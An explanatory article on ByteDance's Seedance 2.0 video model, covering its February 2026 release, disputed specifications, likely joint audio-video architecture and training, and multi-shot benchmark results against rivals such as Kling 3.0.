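# Seedance 2.0: ByteDance's AI video model and its release in February 2026

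## What Seedance 2.0 is and how it was released

Seedance 2.0 is a video generation model from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company that owns TikTok. Users describe a scene in words and can add pictures, video clips and sound recordings for the model to draw on. It produces videos of up to fifteen seconds, often in several shots, with speech, music and sound effects. ByteDance let a first group of people try the model on 7 February 2026 and officially announced it on 12 February, without a launch event. By then, clips from the test had already spread widely online, along with several wrong figures about what the model could do.

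### ByteDance and its products

ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, built Seedance 2.0. Seed also makes Seedream, a family of models for generating and editing images, and the language models behind Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. Seed 2.0, which ByteDance presented two days after the video model in *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), is a series of language models and separate from Seedance 2.0. In the video model's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the Seed team writes that its technology supports video generation services for "billion-level daily active users". That presumably counts everyone who uses ByteDance's apps, since far fewer people generate videos.

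People reach the model through other ByteDance services, most of which have one name in China and another abroad.

| Name in China | Name abroad | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Jimeng | Dreamina | A service for generating images and video, where testing of Seedance 2.0 began |
| Doubao | – | A chatbot with a page for making videos |
| Jianying | CapCut | A video editing app |
| Volcano Engine | BytePlus | A cloud business that sells companies access to ByteDance's models |

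Other firms buy access to the model and resell it as part of their own subscriptions. Some of them advertised Seedance 2.0 on their websites before they had access to it.

### What a video generation model does

A video is a series of still pictures, commonly 24 per second, so a fifteen-second clip at that rate has 360. A video generation model has to generate all of them, and each must fit both the user's description and the pictures around it. For example, a coat has to keep the same buttons from one picture to the next, and a dropped cup has to fall at a believable speed. The model is a neural network that learns patterns of appearance and movement from a very large collection of existing footage, not from rules that someone programs in. When a user asks for a clip, the model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into pictures. The noise differs each time, so the same request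 produces a different clip on each attempt, and users often make several and keep the best.

At the end of 2025 the leading models could already turn a written description into a short, realistic clip with sound, but not reliably. The best known were Sora 2 from OpenAI, Veo 3.1 from Google and Kling 2.6 from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that competes with ByteDance. In the technical report, ByteDance used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate clips that these models had made from text alone. For quality of motion, 71% of Kling 2.6's clips scored at least 3, compared with 67% for Veo 3.1 and 65% for Sora 2 Pro, the stronger version of Sora 2. The models did worse at following the description, with 63% of Sora 2 Pro's clips scoring at least 3, compared with 54% for Veo 3.1 and 42% for Kling 2.6. ByteDance designed this test and had an interest in the outcome, though its own previous model came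 last on motion, at 47%.

Longer scenes took manual work. PetaPixel, in *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026), reproduced a post by a Chinese AI entrepreneur who described the usual routine as trying one video model after another until a usable shot turned up, then joining the shots in an editing program.

Seedance was less than a year old when version 2.0 came out. Version 1.0, released in June 2025, made silent clips. Version 1.5 Pro added synchronized sound in December 2025, including speech with matching lip movements.

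### From limited test to official launch

ByteDance appears to have had a finished version of Seedance 2.0 by late January. The model's identifier on Volcano Engine is "doubao-seedance-2-0-260128", and the last six digits seem to stand for 28 January 2026, ten days before outsiders first used the model.

Testing began on Jimeng on Saturday 7 February, but press reports disagreed about how many people could take part. The Chinese news site Sixth Tone, in *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*, wrote of "open testing". The consultancy Trivium China, in *ByteDance’s seedance 2.0 sets a new bar in AI video* (2026), wrote that ByteDance had "quietly rolled out" the model to a limited group, and The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* also described a beta for a few users on the Jimeng website. Limited access is more likely.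 PetaPixel passed on the same account from the South China Morning Post, and even Sixth Tone added that ByteDance was extending access gradually and charging for it in points, Jimeng's internal currency. The entrepreneur whose post PetaPixel reproduced was an early user. When he posted on 7 February, he had already made a fifteen-second martial-arts fight with a character belonging to his company.

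On Monday 9 February the technology blogger Pan Tianhong showed that the model could recreate his voice from a photograph, and his video drew millions of views. Within three days of opening the test, ByteDance restricted the use of real people's likenesses. Shares in several Chinese media and AI companies also rose that Monday.

ByteDance's official announcement, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), came on Thursday 12 February but begins "We recently launched Seedance 2.0". The test was already public knowledge, and the announcement mainly added a description of the model, a set of demonstration clips and a summary of ByteDance's own evaluation. Access had also widened by the next day, when KrASIA's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.0* listed the model as available on Dreamina, Doubao and Model Ark, the part of Volcano Engine that offers AI models to businesses. The launch came just before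 the Spring Festival holiday, with Chinese New Year on 17 February, and one of ByteDance's demonstration prompts was for a family photo album that comes to life for the Year of the Horse.

Reported launch dates conflict mostly because writers used "launch" for two events five days apart. IBTimes UK's *Seedance 2.0* gives 7 February, the first day of testing, while LatestLY's *What Is Seedance 2.0?* (2026) gives 12 February, the day of the announcement. Cheng's China Daily article, *ByteDance launch of next-gen AI video model boosts Chinese tech stocks* (2026), dates the "pre-release version" to Sunday 8 February, one day later than Sixth Tone did. A one-day error is easy to make when access opens gradually over a weekend without an announcement. *Seedance 2.0 signals big shift in AI sector* (2026), posted by the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade on 12 February, still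 described the model as "in limited testing", which went out of date the same day. The Seed team's technical report dates the Chinese release only to "early February".

These dates are all for China. ByteDance paused the release abroad in mid-March and resumed it through CapCut late that month, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*.

### What the model accepts and produces

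The most dependable figures come from the technical report that ByteDance's engineers wrote after the launch, which includes rankings from 8 April 2026. Seedance 2.0 generates clips of 4 to 15 seconds with sound, at native resolutions of 480p and 720p. The number is the picture's height in pixels, so a widescreen 720p frame measures 1,280 by 720. "Native" means that the model itself generates all of those pixels. Separate software can enlarge the video afterwards, but it has to estimate the extra detail.

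Besides the written prompt, a user can supply up to 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips. The Decoder reported an overall limit of 12 files. ByteDance also offers Seedance 2.0 Fast, a variant for users who want faster results.

Many people first read more impressive figures for the model. Within three days of the start of testing, news sites had reported 2K resolution, two-minute clips, and generation 30% faster than before. These figures came from different sources.

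The two-minute figure has the weakest basis. It comes from ChatAI's *ByteDance Introduces Seedance 2.0 With Longer, Multi-Shot AI Video Generation* (2026), an AI-assisted article of 9 February that described "up to two-minute, 1080p clips from a single prompt". The article named WaveSpeedAI, a company that resells access to video models, as the basis for its analysis. WaveSpeedAI has since revised its own post, *Seedance 2.0 Coming Soon*, which now contains no two-minute figure and gives inconsistent lengths, "5-30+ seconds per clip" in one list and 4 to 15 seconds in another. Before the release, another reseller, Atlas Cloud, predicted continuous videos of 30 to 60 seconds in *Seedance 2.0 即将发布* ("Seedance 2.0 coming soon"). It labelled this as a prediction, but such labels are easily lost when another site summarises the post.

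ByteDance's announcement of 12 February gives a maximum clip length of fifteen seconds. Users can make longer videos by having the model extend a finished clip. The two-minute figure may refer to such chained clips, but they take several generations, which does not fit ChatAI's "single prompt". Even the next version could not generate two minutes at once. When ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) advertised 30 seconds per generation as a main improvement.

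The claim of 2K resolution is harder to dismiss, because Cheng attributed it to ByteDance's website. "2K" is a loose term, but for widescreen video it often means 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, four times as many as 720p. IBTimes UK and LatestLY repeated the claim, LatestLY on the day of the official announcement, which gives no resolution. The claim would have seemed plausible to readers, because ByteDance had advertised Seedance 1.0 with "1080p videos", according to rgb.ir's *The Seedance family, from 1.0 to 2.5*, and a successor would normally have a higher resolution.

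The most likely explanation is that the 2K video was enlarged after the model generated it at a lower resolution. Cheng wrote that the model "can export content in 2K resolution", and a service can export a larger file than the model generated. Sixth Tone mentioned higher resolution among the extras for Jimeng members who pay more. By March, Atlas Cloud was selling 1080p and 2K video that a separate program, FlashVSR, had enlarged from the model's native 720p. This shows how a 720p model can be offered with 2K output, but it doesn't prove what ByteDance meant on its website in February.

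Cheng, again citing ByteDance's website, described Seedance 2.0 as 30% faster than Seedance 1.5, and ChatAI also compared it with the earlier version. PetaPixel wrote that the model "can reportedly generate 2K video 30% faster than other models", which turns an improvement on ByteDance's previous product into a lead over its competitors. The official announcement dropped the figure. Waiting times reported in the first week vary too much to test it. CCPIT reported roughly 60 seconds for a sequence of several shots with sound, while the entrepreneur with the martial-arts clip reported five minutes, possibly including time in a queue. The 30% may well be true of some setting on ByteDance's servers, but no published measurement supports it.

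Higher resolutions came later. On 16 April 2026 the software company TeamDay, in *Seedance 2.0* (2026), offered its customers video "up to 1080p" through ByteDance's ModelArk, and the documentation in Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0* includes a 1080p example. At a Volcano Engine conference in June, ByteDance went well beyond the earlier 2K claim by adding native 4K, which has nine times as many pixels as 720p, along with finer gradations of colour, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation*. The Fast variant still stops at 720p, and the maximum clip length is still fifteen seconds, according to *Seedance 2.0*, a customer guide from Artlist, which supplies material to video makers.

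## How picture and sound are generated together

Seedance 2.0 generates a clip's pictures and soundtrack in the same process, which engineers call joint audio-video generation. ByteDance has published little about how the model does this. Its launch announcement describes a "unified multimodal audio-video joint generation architecture" and mentions "the efficiency of a sparse architecture". The Seed team's technical report adds that the architecture is "large-scale", but almost everything else in it is test results. Neither document gives the number of parameters (the values a network learns in training), the number of layers, or the footage used for training. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, also lists the model's parameter count, architecture and training footage as undisclosed.

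ByteDance was more open about the earlier versions.

| | Seedance 1.0 | Seedance 1.5 Pro | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network design | Types of layer, compression ratios | Two branches and a linking module, without dimensions | "Unified" and "sparse" |
| Training data | Public and licensed footage, with the filtering steps | General description of the selection process | Not published |
| Training stages | Detailed | Brief | Not published |
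| Acceleration | Detailed | Brief | Not published |

Some articles say Seedance 2.0 has a "dual-branch" design, with one part of the network for pictures and another for sound. That term comes from *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), ByteDance's report on the previous version, and ByteDance doesn't use it in either document about 2.0. The launch announcement contrasts the "synchronized" generation of version 1.5 with the "unified" generation of 2.0, which could mean that the two branches have become one network. But ByteDance had already called the two-branch design of 1.5 Pro "unified" in *Sound and Vision, All in One Take* (2025), so the word doesn't show whether the design changed.

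The design of 1.5 Pro is still the best available guide to how 2.0 probably works. The 1.5 Pro report is short and contains no formulas, so the explanation below also draws on ByteDance's longer report on version 1.0 and on papers about similar models from other developers.

### Compressing picture and sound

Video models work on a compressed version of the clip, called a latent representation, and convert it to pixels at the end. Generating every pixel directly would take too much computing, since a single widescreen 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, each with three colour values.

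A separate network, the autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses footage into the latent representation and a decoder that turns it back into footage. ByteDance's paper *Seedance 1.0* (2025) gives the ratios for the first version. Each block of 4 frames by 16 by 16 pixels holds 3,072 colour values, which the encoder replaces with 48 numbers, a 64-fold reduction. Four 720p frames become a grid of 80 by 45 positions, each called a token.

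Compression also limits quality, because the decoder can't reproduce detail that the latent representation can't hold. Seedance 1.0 further reduced computation by generating video at 480p first. A second diffusion model, the refiner, then enlarged it to 720p or 1080p and added detail. ByteDance hasn't disclosed whether Seedance 2.0 also uses a refiner to produce its 720p output.

Sound goes through a similar process. Ma, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning*, first convert a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment, and then compress it with an audio autoencoder. Skywork AI's model for video with sound, described in the company's report *SkyReels-V4* (2026), compresses five seconds of sound, or 220,500 measurements of the sound wave, into 218 tokens of about 23 milliseconds each. The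 pictures for the same five seconds are divided into 21 time steps, so each step corresponds to about ten sound tokens.

### From noise to a finished clip

A network called a diffusion transformer refines noise into a clip. To train it, engineers take a real clip, compress it into a latent representation, and mix that with random noise. The network must then predict the direction from this mixture to the clean clip.

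Seedance 1.0 uses a version of this method called flow matching with velocity prediction. ByteDance hasn't published the formula for picture and sound together, but Skywork AI has published one for SkyReels-V4, which also has two branches. The noisy mixtures are

$$z_V^t = t\,z_V + (1-t)\,\epsilon_V, \qquad z_A^t = t\,z_A + (1-t)\,\epsilon_A$$

and training makes the following error as small as possible:

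$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\|v_\theta^V(t, z_V^t, z_A^t, c) - (z_V - \epsilon_V)\right\|^2 + \left\|v_\theta^A(t, z_A^t, z_V^t, c) - (z_A - \epsilon_A)\right\|^2\,\right]$$

- $z_V$ and $z_A$ are the latent representations of the real video and its real sound.
- $\epsilon_V$ and $\epsilon_A$ are random noise of the same size, drawn from a normal distribution.
- $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture: 0 is pure noise and 1 is the clean clip.
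- $z_V^t$ and $z_A^t$ are the noisy video and sound at that setting.
- $c$ is the guidance, such as the user's description.
- $v_\theta^V$ and $v_\theta^A$ are the network's predictions for video and sound, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
- $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared differences, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many clips, noise samples and values of $t$.
- $L$ is the resulting average error.

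The target, $z - \epsilon$, is the direction from the noise to the clean clip. Suppose one number in the latent representation should be 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At $t = 0.25$ the mixture is −0.1, and the target is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Moving from −0.1 in that direction for the remaining 0.75 gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the clean value.

When a user asks for a new clip, the model has no clean version to aim at, so it predicts a direction from the noise, moves a short way and predicts again. It can't go the whole way in one step, because many different clips fit the same noise and description, and the first prediction is roughly an average of them. Each step narrows the range of possible clips. Models of this kind commonly need dozens of steps unless engineers shorten the process.

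The training is joint because the video and sound predictions each depend on both noisy inputs, $z_V^t$ and $z_A^t$. If each prediction depended only on its own noisy input, the formula would describe two separate models trained side by side.

### The two branches and their link

In Seedance 1.5 Pro, one branch of the network processes the video tokens and the other processes the sound tokens. Both branches are transformers, which use an operation called attention. For each token, attention calculates how relevant every other token is and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. A token that covers part of a sword can draw on tokens that cover the same sword a moment earlier, so the blade keeps its shape.

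A "cross-modal joint module" links the branches. ByteDance writes that it allows "deep cross-modal interaction" but doesn't explain its structure. Other developers have used two kinds of link. In one, each branch runs its own attention, then an extra stage draws information from the other branch. SkyReels-V4 does this in every layer: the sound tokens first take in information from the video, and the video tokens then take in information from the updated sound. The other kind puts all tokens into one shared attention operation. ByteDance has the resources for either, though Ma and colleagues write that models with shared attention usually need about a billion or more pairs of video and sound for training, whereas extra stages can connect two existing models with much less data.

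The link also needs a shared time scale, since sound has more tokens per second than video. SkyReels-V4 multiplies the position of each sound token by 21/218, or about 0.096. For example, a sound three seconds into a five-second clip falls at token 131. Its scaled position is 12.6, which matches the position of that moment's images among the video's 21 time steps.

Even with the clock, the network has to learn which part of the picture belongs to which sound. Ma and colleagues found that Ovi, an open two-branch model, often got this link wrong for parts of the scene that make no noise. Background areas drew heavily on the last sound token, whatever that sound was. Their own model lets each video step draw only on sound from about the same time and adds tokens that stand for "nothing relevant here". These changes sped up training and improved the results.

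### The sound of a blade

One of ByteDance's demonstration prompts for Seedance 2.0 describes two swordsmen charging at each other in a rainy bamboo forest. The film switches to extreme slow motion when their weapons meet, and the clang has to come at exactly that moment.

In joint generation, the picture and soundtrack both start as noise. The early steps usually settle the broad outline, such as two figures closing in on each other and a soundtrack of rain with a louder moment somewhere in the middle. If the video branch then makes their blades meet slightly later, the sound branch receives that information and can move the clang as well. A sharp burst in the unfinished soundtrack also makes it more likely that the blades meet at that point in the picture. By the time the later steps fill in the details, the picture and sound should agree.

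A model that adds sound afterwards works from a finished film. It has to detect from the pictures when the blades touch, and rain, blur or an arm in front of the camera can hide the contact. If the blades miss, the model can't correct the picture, so it has to leave out the clang or play it over the miss. Ma and colleagues write that such pipelines "inherently struggle" with precise timing. However, a finished picture is clearer than the half-noisy one that a joint model works from, and a human sound editor can still place a clang on the exact frame by hand. Joint generation does better only if the link between picture and sound works well.

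Some experimental evidence suggests that sound improves the picture. In *Does Hearing Help Seeing?*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) trained matching models on the same video with and without sound. Their larger dataset had 106,717 five-second training clips, and a smaller one included recordings of a stick hitting various surfaces. When they compared only the pictures, the model trained with sound produced more believable movement and contact, while the video-only model more often kept objects from touching. The researchers argue that a network can predict the sound of an impact only if it has learned when and how things collide. The clips were only 192 by 320 pixels, and the experiment didn't include a model that adds sound afterwards. The results therefore support the idea that sound helps a model show the blades meeting, but they don't measure how well the clang is timed.

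### Training with human ratings

Training on a large amount of footage teaches a model to produce typical video, which isn't always what people prefer. ByteDance therefore gave Seedance 1.5 Pro two further stages of training.

In supervised fine-tuning, engineers continue training the model on a smaller set of carefully chosen clips. ByteDance has described how it chose these clips only for Seedance 1.0. Its team defined several hundred categories by style, type of movement and other features, collected good examples for each, and had people check the clips' written descriptions. The team then trained separate copies of the model on different parts of the set and merged them into one.

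The final stage uses reward models, networks that predict how people would rate a clip. For Seedance 1.0, raters looked at groups of clips and picked the best and worst for one quality at a time. The clip picked as best also had to be no worse than the one picked as worst in the remaining qualities. ByteDance used these choices to train three reward models, one for basics such as matching the description and keeping bodies intact, one for motion and one for visual appeal. The video model then generated clips, the reward models scored them, and ByteDance adjusted the video model to raise the combined score, repeating the process over several rounds. For 1.5 Pro, it adapted the method to clips with sound and added audio quality to the scoring.

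Separate scores help because a model can improve on one quality at the expense of another. In the 1.5 Pro report, ByteDance observes that several leading models generate slow motion, which makes movement look more stable but less lively. A reward for stability alone would encourage slow motion.

### Making generation faster

Each denoising step runs the whole network, so using fewer steps makes generation faster. ByteDance reduced the number of steps through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to do in one step what the original does in several. For Seedance 1.0, the first round of distillation divided the path from noise to clip into segments and trained the student to cross each one in fewer steps. This alone made the diffusion transformer four times faster. In a later round, another network learned from human preferences to spot faults caused by skipping steps, and the student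 learned to avoid them. A slimmer decoder halved the time needed to turn the latent representation into pixels. With these changes, Seedance 1.0 made a five-second 1080p video in 41.4 seconds on an Nvidia L20 chip.

To run faster, Seedance 1.5 Pro combines distillation with storing numbers at lower precision and dividing the work among several processors. ByteDance says these techniques together make it more than ten times faster. It doesn't name the baseline, presumably the same model without them, so the figure doesn't show whether 1.5 Pro is faster than its competitors. ByteDance also says the model lost no performance. It based a similar claim about Seedance 1.0 on expert ratings of four qualities, but the 1.5 Pro report has no such comparison.

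The "sparse architecture" of Seedance 2.0 probably also makes the model faster. A sparse network does only part of its possible computation for each token, usually in one of two ways. A mixture of experts divides some layers into many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can have many parameters without using them all each time. Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons between tokens. In full attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the clip's length. At Seedance 1.0's compression, fifteen seconds of 720p video would have about 324,000 tokens, so a layer with full attention would compare over 100 billion pairs.

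ByteDance has used sparse attention before. Some layers of Seedance 1.0 compare tokens only within small windows of the picture, and its engineers also skipped less important comparisons when running the finished model. The "sparse architecture" of Seedance 2.0 could plausibly mean sparse attention too, but the term fits a mixture of experts equally well, and the model could use both.

### Two-channel sound and its faults

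Seedance 2.0 produces two-channel sound, with separate signals for the left and right ear, so a blade that strikes on the left of the picture can be louder in the left channel. The launch announcement calls this stereo, while the technical report calls it "binaural", which usually means sound made for headphones that imitates how a noise reaches each ear. ByteDance doesn't explain the difference. Its tests call the soundtrack "dual-channel", which is easy to confuse with "dual-branch", a term that describes the network.

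ByteDance also advertises "multi-track" output of music, sound effects and voices. The term appears to mean that the model layers them in one soundtrack, since neither document mentions separate files that an editor could adjust.

Although ByteDance's raters scored the sound of 2.0 well above that of 1.5, the company admits several faults. The launch announcement mentions "occasional audio distortion", and the technical report also lists noise and lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers. ByteDance doesn't give the causes. Distortion could come from detail lost in compressing the sound or from too few denoising steps.

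ByteDance had already named conversations between several characters as a weakness, along with singing, when it released 1.5 Pro. Such conversations are probably hard because the model has to match each voice to the right mouth and keep the other mouths still, as well as get the timing right, and the mouths take up only a small part of the picture.

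## How one prompt becomes several shots

Seedance 2.0 can produce several shots, and the cuts between them, from a single prompt, which is called multi-shot generation. A shot is a stretch of uninterrupted filming, and a cut is the instant change from one shot to the next. Films usually show a conversation in several shots, with the camera first on one speaker and then on the other.

### What stays the same across a cut

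Suppose the first shot shows two people at a café table and the second is a close-up of one of them. The camera angle and the shot size (how much of the scene fits in the frame) have to change noticeably, because a very small change looks like a mistake. Almost everything else has to stay the same, including the face, the clothes, the room and the light. A half-empty cup must stay half empty, and if the person is in the middle of a sentence, the voice must continue unchanged.

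Film-makers normally keep the camera on one side of an imaginary line between two people, a convention known as the 180-degree rule. If the camera crosses the line, the two seem to swap places. *PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video models follow this rule and keep positions, relative sizes, the state of objects and the direction of people's gaze consistent between shots. Many generated shots looked convincing individually, but objects changed state or people jumped to another place at the cut. ByteDance's raters also look for violations of the 180-degree rule, mismatched shot sizes, repetitive views and uneven pacing, according to the company's technical report.

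### Why earlier models lost consistency

Most earlier models learned from clips that each contained a single shot, because their developers used software to split longer videos at the cuts. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 video systems and found that models trained this way seldom cut unless the scene changes. In one test, the researchers gave Kling 2.6 scripts for four-second videos, each with two shots and a plain cut between them. The model produced two shots for 15 of the 22 scripts that moved to a new place, but for none of the 37 that stayed in the same place. The café conversation also stays in the same place.

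Users therefore generated each shot separately and joined them afterwards. Each shot started from new noise, and a written description doesn't specify most of a person's appearance. "A woman with short hair in a red dress" fits many faces, so the second shot could easily show a different woman. Some systems start every shot from a prepared picture of the same character, which helps keep the face consistent but doesn't fully determine what happens later in the shot.

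Huang and colleagues' results show how large the problem can be. VideoGen-of-Thought, a research system that generates its shots independently, scored 47.4 out of 100 for keeping people and objects consistent and 41.6 for backgrounds. Seedance 2.0 scored 94.1 and 86.1. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the research system's weakness was consistency between shots rather than visual quality, where it scored slightly higher than Seedance 2.0.

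### How Seedance 1.0 learned to cut

ByteDance has published its multi-shot method only for the first version, in the paper *Seedance 1.0*. Its engineers cut long training videos into clips of up to 12 seconds and allowed a clip to contain several shots if they formed a coherent sequence. A single clip could therefore show the same person from different angles. Each shot had its own detailed description of the action, the camera movement and the appearance of people and places. The shots stayed in the order of the action.

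The network also needs to learn which description belongs to which shot. Attention, the operation that compares tokens, doesn't take their order into account by itself, so engineers have to add information about position. Seedance 1.0 uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each token's numbers by an angle that depends on its position. In the simplest case, with one position per token, the relevance score is

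$$s_{m,n} = (R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

- $q$ is a list of numbers for what the token at position $m$ is looking for.
- $k$ is a list of numbers for what the token at position $n$ has to offer.
- $R_m$ is a rotation by an angle proportional to $m$.
- $s_{m,n}$ is the score that determines how strongly the first token draws on the second.

Positions appear on the right-hand side only as the difference $n-m$, so the network can learn how relevant tokens are at different distances. Picture tokens have three positions, for time, height and width, and text tokens have an additional position for their place in the text. ByteDance writes that this scheme can handle sequences that alternate text and pictures. The second description can then be next to the second shot, and the network can learn to rely mainly on the nearby description. This is a reconstruction, because ByteDance hasn't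 published the exact numbering.

Two types of layer carry information between the shots. Spatial layers compare the tokens in a single frame with each other and with the text. Temporal layers compare tokens from the same region of the picture across all frames, including frames on the other side of a cut. Suppose a woman's face is small and on the left in the first shot but fills the frame in the third. Spatial layers can spread information about the face across the frame, and temporal layers can carry it to the later shot. All the shots also develop from noise together, so the network can adjust each one to the others at every step, which it can't do when shots are generated separately.

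Few users write a detailed description of every shot. ByteDance therefore added a language model, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, that rewrites prompts in the style of the training descriptions. The engineers first trained it on annotated examples. Because it sometimes changed the meaning of a prompt, they trained it further on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites. This model may also plan the shots when a user doesn't specify them, but ByteDance doesn't say whether it does.

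It's unclear how much of this applies to Seedance 2.0. The technical report for 2.0 says the model can "autonomously plan shot sequencing" but doesn't explain how. ByteDance very probably still trains on clips with several shots, since the model has to learn about cuts from somewhere, and it probably still rewrites prompts. It's less certain that 2.0 still uses the position encoding and the two types of layer, because the architecture has changed. Version 1.0 didn't generate sound, so its method doesn't explain how 2.0 keeps a voice the same across a cut.

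### The bamboo forest duel, shot by shot

The prompt for the bamboo forest sword fight in ByteDance's launch announcement describes a sequence of shots without numbering or timing them. It explicitly mentions only one cut, at the very end. The table shows one way to divide the prompt into shots.

| Shot | What the prompt describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A swordsman in white and a fighter in a straw cape face each other. The camera moves slowly in between them, and the focus shifts between raindrops and sword hilts. Only the rain is audible. | Who stands on which side, and how long they wait |
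| 2 | Thunder cracks and both men charge. A fast sideways camera movement shows their feet splashing through mud. | Whether the charge begins before or after the cut |
| 3 | The blades meet in extreme slow motion, throwing out rings of rainwater and slicing bamboo leaves. | The angle and shot size, and how long the slow motion lasts |
| 4 | At normal speed, the men land back to back. The hat of the man in the cape splits open. | The angle and shot size, and where each man lands |

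The slow motion could also begin without a cut, as a change of speed within the second shot. The prompt allows either.

The first shot fixes the faces, the costumes, the forest and the light for the rest of the clip. It also determines which way each man runs in the second shot, where the man who stood on the left has to run to the right. By the fourth shot the men have presumably passed each other, so they should have changed sides. The hat has to stay whole for three shots and then break, and the white costume should still show any mud from the charge. The sound of the rain should continue across the cuts, except where the slow motion calls for a different sound.

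### Specifying the shots or leaving them open

Other prompts specify the number, order and content of the shots, leaving only the details and timing to the model. An example in *Seedance 1.0* begins with a fairly wide shot of a woman in a long red dress crying outside a bar. The prompt then calls for a cut to a close-up of the cigarette ends and empty bottles at her feet, and another cut to a man in a suit who pats her on the shoulder.

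ByteDance's prompt for a 1920s Charleston dance is much looser. It describes the dancers and a moving camera, with close-ups of their feet in between, but doesn't specify how many close-ups or when, so the model has to plan these itself. In a review reported by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, the blogger Pan Tianhong said Seedance 2.0's fight scenes had varied compositions and frequent changes of angle, much as a human director would film them.

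Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 sequences with an average of 5.3 shots. Seedance scored 0.793 out of 1 with a prompt for each shot and 0.766 with one overall prompt. All 15 qualities they measured both ways scored lower with the overall prompt, but none by more than 0.04. Leaving the planning to the model therefore slightly reduces consistency.

Researchers used automatic raters to score how well systems turned an overall prompt into a coherent series of shots. Seedance scored 0.865, well ahead of two open systems, LTX-2.3 at 0.624 and VideoGen-of-Thought at 0.535. The comparison didn't include Kling or Veo. The researchers checked the automatic raters against human experts on only 25 sequences, where the two agreed fairly well.

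### Smooth cuts and accurate cuts

A video can cut smoothly between shots without cutting where the user wanted. SeedVideoBench 2.0, ByteDance's own test, rates most qualities from 1 to 5 and includes editing rhythm among its 30 categories for text-to-video, where the model works from words alone. In that category, Seedance 2.0 scored 4.21 for motion, its third-highest motion score, but only 3.14 for following the prompt, its sixth-lowest score for that quality. Its averages across the whole test were closer, at 3.75 for motion and 3.43 for prompt following, so stricter marking of prompt following can't explain the whole gap.

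Seedance 2.0's lead was also much smaller on following the prompt than on motion. It was 1.07 points ahead of Kling 3.0, the runner-up, on motion, but only 0.21 ahead of Sora 2 Pro on following the prompt. The fractions in the scores suggest that the category has about 14 clips per model, so a lead of 0.21 would amount to three rating points in total.

Seedance 2.0 did better in image-to-video, where the user supplies a starting picture as well as words. With scripts for fifteen-second clips, it scored 3.87 for following the prompt, compared with 3.00 for Kling 3.0. If the scripts mainly list events, this fits with the weaker result for editing rhythm, because a clip can score well by showing the right events in the right order even if the cuts are mistimed. ByteDance hasn't published the test prompts, but other researchers have measured events and cuts separately.

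Huang and colleagues wrote 300 scripts that specify the time, content and camera position of each shot and the type of transition to the next. In *Beyond Coherence*, Zeng, Liao and colleagues (2026) used 295 prompts with detailed editing instructions for fifteen-second clips. The table shows scores from both tests on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Quality | Test | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
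| Cuts at the right time, 4- and 8-second clips | Huang and colleagues | 70.0 | 82.4 |
| Cuts at the right time, 15-second clips | Huang and colleagues | 51.8 | 74.5 |
| Right number of shots | Zeng and colleagues | 86.5 | 95.6 |
| Right length of shots | Zeng and colleagues | 73.9 | 91.1 |
| Right events in each shot | Zeng and colleagues | 80.0 | 73.7 |
| Same faces across cuts, 4- and 8-second clips | Huang and colleagues | 78.3 | 58.6 |

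Kling 3.0 is clearly better at cutting on time, while Seedance 2.0 is better at keeping faces the same and much better at gradual transitions. In Huang and colleagues' shorter clips, Seedance produced 79% of the requested dissolves, in which one picture blends into the next, and 75% of the fades. Kling produced none of the dissolves and 10% of the fades, and usually made a plain cut instead.

Zeng and colleagues put Seedance 6.3 points ahead on events, but on a similar measure by Huang and colleagues it led by only 1.5 points in the shorter clips and trailed by 2.9 points at fifteen seconds. These results only partly support the large lead that ByteDance reported for fifteen-second scripts, though ByteDance's test also supplied a starting picture.

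Huang and colleagues gave Seedance 2.0 an overall score of 79.6 and Kling 3.0 a score of 74.3. MiniMax H3, which anyone can download, nearly matched Seedance at 78.9. An Alibaba model rated some of the qualities, and the ranking hardly changed when the researchers used a ByteDance model instead. Some of Zeng's co-authors work at Alibaba, but Alibaba's video model, Wan 2.7, scored well below both Seedance and Kling in their test.

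Seedance's weak timing may come from the descriptions used to train it. ByteDance says those for version 1.0 covered actions, camera movements and appearance, but doesn't mention times. A model trained on such descriptions would learn the order of shots more easily than their exact length. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, Seedance 2.5 improved on shot length, scoring 84.8, but its score for showing the right events fell to 76.6.

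Adding shots generally makes the task harder, but the first cut seems to have the largest effect. *CAST-Bench* (2026), a test of whether sounds match their sources, compared Seedance 2.0, Wan 2.7 and Kling 3.0 on clips with one to nine shots. Seedance scored highest throughout, and all three models' scores dropped most between one shot and two. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, transitions got steadily worse as the number of shots increased, and Seedance 2.0's score fell from 52.2 with two shots to 44.1 with five or six.

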